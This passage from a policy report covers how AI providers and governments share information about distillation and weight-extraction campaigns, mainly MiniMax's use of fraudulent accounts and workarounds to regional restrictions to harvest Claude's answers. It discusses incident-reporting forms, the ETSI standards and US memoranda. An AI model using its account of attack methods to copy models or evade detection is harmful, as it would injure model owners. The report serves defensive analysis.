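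The Just Security article argues that narrow exchanges about account networks and attack methods would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. Cautious company lawyers would still want to review each exchange. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote that position into a 2015 law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless renewed. The article is not a neutral source, because its author belongs to the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the agencies for a similar statement on AI, but the Bloomberg report suggests that the uncertainty is real. Part of the uncertainty may arise because the status of copying itself is unsettled. A company can point to the 2014 statement more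 easily if it treats a campaign as a cybersecurity incident than if it treats it as a breach of contract.

### Three proposed remedies

*Mind the Gap* proposes demonstrating the root cause of an attack on a public model, so that the reporter reveals nothing about the private one. This suits precise extraction. Carlini's team showed that its method recovered the right weights by attacking open models, whose weights anyone can check. The proposal helps much less with distillation. Researchers can copy an open Llama model to show that distillation works, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did, but that is not in doubt. Other providers need to know how MiniMax's operators got and kept their accounts, which researchers can't demonstrate on a downloaded model because running it doesn't require an account with a provider.

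Reporters could also disclose cases in batches. This would make it harder for an operator to work out which of its actions had led to its detection, and reviewers would have less repetitive work. But batching delays disclosure, and operators can adapt within a day, as MiniMax did, so a quarterly batch would probably reach other providers too late. Batches are better for lessons that stay useful for months. For example, Anthropic found that operators most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and other providers with similar programmes can act on that long after the accounts are gone.

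The most ambitious proposal is an independent body, which Bieringer and colleagues, in their later paper, compare to the organisations that issue CVE numbers. They say that someone will have to review and label incidents as their number grows. The OECD's monitor grew from over 4,500 entries in June 2025 to over 16,600 in July 2026, though most are unrelated to security.

For extraction, such a body could do more than issue numbers. If Anthropic and OpenAI each sent it coded payment details, it could tell both companies when the same operator was using their services, without revealing either company's customers to the other. It could also check a provider's count of exchanges against the logs, which would answer the complaint that the accusers judge their own evidence. But its store of logs and detection methods would be an attractive target for the operators it tracked. It would also have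 no power to inspect an accused company's training records, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept findings from an organisation funded by their American competitors.

### A form for reporting incidents

Bieringer and colleagues held calls with twelve experts in mid-2024 to find out what they wanted from a reporting scheme. The resulting form has 30 fields. Some cover the AI system and its weakness, including the model's version, its intended use and the method of attack. Others cover who had access to what during the incident, which security measures were in place, and whether anyone acted on purpose. A third group covers the consequences. The reporter can skip any question or stay anonymous.

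The form has separate entries for weaknesses and incidents, which the reporter links by number. One weakness can lead to many incidents, and one incident can involve several weaknesses. This solves part of the problem with distillation, because a register could describe the general weakness once and link each new campaign to it.

In a pilot, three of the researchers independently used the form to tag five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of tags two people shared divided by the number of different tags they used between them. The average was 0.71, with a range from 0.65 to 0.78. Two people would score 0.71 if they used six tags each and five were the same. ChatGPT also filled in the form, but its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and the researchers recommend using language models only as an aid to people.

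An agreement score of 0.71 is encouraging, but it comes from five incidents coded by people who had helped design the form. Someone using the form for the first time would probably agree with them less. The coders disagreed most about harm and about whether an incident could affect other systems, both of which are hard to judge when a model has been copied.

Early reviewers called the form bureaucratic and said it required information that a reporter might not have or might not want to share outside the company. One field is for as precise a specification of the model as possible, and the researchers suggest including links to the weights, which a company reporting an attempt to copy its model would be unlikely to share.

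### The ETSI standard

Bieringer and colleagues say that in late 2025 their form became the basis for a standard on exchanging security information at ETSI, a European standards organisation. The standard was unfinished when they updated their paper, which discusses what could follow if ETSI accepts the form.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1*, published in March 2026, is a technical specification for directories that help people find incident databases and related resources. It follows the design of Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software flaws. Each directory record needs only five items: the version of the format, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. An optional sixth item can restrict access, for instance to "Members only". A group of AI companies could therefore list a shared collection of detection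 signals without opening it to everyone.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) specifies a general incident record, based on the OECD's work, with 30 fields, most of them optional. They include severity, the type of harm, the country and whether the event was intentional, but none is specifically for the method of attack or the attacker's access. *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that gaps like these could keep security specialists from using the OECD's framework, and recommends extra fields for attacks. It shares authors with *Mind the Gap*, so it is not independent support for the form. ETSI has planned a Part 3, "Security Container", which is the natural place for the fields that Bieringer and colleagues propose.

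### The MiniMax campaign on the form

The table fills in the form of Bieringer and colleagues for MiniMax's campaign against Claude, using what Anthropic made public in February 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | **Blank** |
| Reporter and organisation | Anthropic |
| Date of the incident | **Blank**; Anthropic published its account on February 23, 2026 |
| Links between weakness and incident | No numbers exist; in words, students can learn from answers, and sign-up checks let in fraudulent accounts |
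| Model type | Generative language model |
| Model version | **Blank**; Claude, including a model released during the campaign |
| Model specification | **Blank**; the weights are secret |
| Intended use | General assistance, including programming |
| Sources of data, weights and code (three fields) | **Blank** |
| Hardware | **Blank** |
| System prompt | **Blank** |
| Attack | Unauthorised distillation |
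| Did the attack target only the model? | No, it also required deceiving Anthropic about who held the accounts |
| Physical environment | No |
| Stage of the model's life | Operation and monitoring |
| Actual use | Collecting answers on coding and the use of tools |
| Access | Queries and answers, through fraudulent accounts |
| Security measures | Regional restrictions, which the operators got around; detection while the campaign was active |
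| Fail-safe measures | **Blank** |
| Intent | Yes, according to Anthropic, which cites request metadata, infrastructure and MiniMax's product plans |
| Rules broken | Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions |
| Resulting harm | **Blank**; Anthropic gives no figure for its losses |
| Effect on security | Loss of confidentiality, if the model's behaviour counts as confidential |
| Could it affect other systems? | Yes, any model whose answers customers can collect |
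| Links to other databases | Incident 1395 in the AI Incident Database, which covers two other campaigns as well |
| Comments | MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges and moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours |

Eleven of the 30 fields stay blank. Some gaps hardly matter, since knowing the hardware and the sources of Claude's training data would not help another provider stop a similar campaign. The missing date matters more, because without it nobody can compare the campaign with traffic on other services. Anthropic could fill in the date and the model version from its own records.

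The form also lacks fields for some of the most useful facts. The size of the campaign goes under "Comments", where software can't easily compare it with the size of other campaigns. The form has no field for the suspected operator, so MiniMax's name appears only in free text. It also has no field for how the owner noticed the campaign, which is what other providers would most like to know. A version for extraction could drop the fields on hardware and training data and add fields for the number of queries and accounts, the first and last dates, the type of account, and the detection method, with the last visible only to trusted members.

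### How companies share information now

MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations can submit incidents themselves, so the initiative doesn't rely on the media as the public databases do. Only participants receive the anonymised data, which means outsiders can't tell how many submissions concern copied models.

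Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large developers can exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, within the limits their lawyers set. Companies also deal with each other directly, and other companies helped Anthropic identify some of the operators it accused in February. This is the clearest public sign that sharing has helped in practice, but the evidence comes from Anthropic itself and concerns attribution. It does not show that a warning from one provider led another to stop a campaign.

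Some reports have gone to politicians instead. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House of Representatives' China committee in a letter that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Defense One (2026) quotes the letter as describing "new, obfuscated methods". Such a letter can persuade lawmakers to act, but a security team would need to know what the methods were.

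Anthropic published larger counts in September, but it had also improved its detectors, so the increase does not show that sharing has failed. A better measure of sharing would be the time between one provider discovering an operator and other providers blocking it. The companies could calculate this from their records and publish an average without naming anyone.

### The White House memorandum

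The US government promised to help on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it went to the heads of federal departments and agencies and took effect at once. It contains four commitments:

- to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and the actors involved
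- to help companies coordinate their defences with each other
- to develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering the campaigns
- to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable

Three of the memorandum's four commitments concern information and defence, and the fourth is only to explore penalties. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story, nevertheless presents the memorandum as a crackdown. The memorandum accuses entities "principally based in China" but, as Defense One points out, names no company. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, argues that the government should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the copiers' access to advanced chips.

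The day after Kratsios signed the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI fits the memorandum's commitments on information and best practices, but it came more than four months later. It repeated some of what AI companies had already disclosed, so it was probably most useful to smaller providers without their own investigators.

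In June, a further memorandum directed senior officials, including the defence secretary and the NSA director, to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and copying (Government Executive, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further and create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report to the government. According to Just Security, the bill does not cover exchanges between companies. Unless Congress or the antitrust agencies address those exchanges separately, a provider that spots a campaign will still have to consult its lawyers before warning a competitor.
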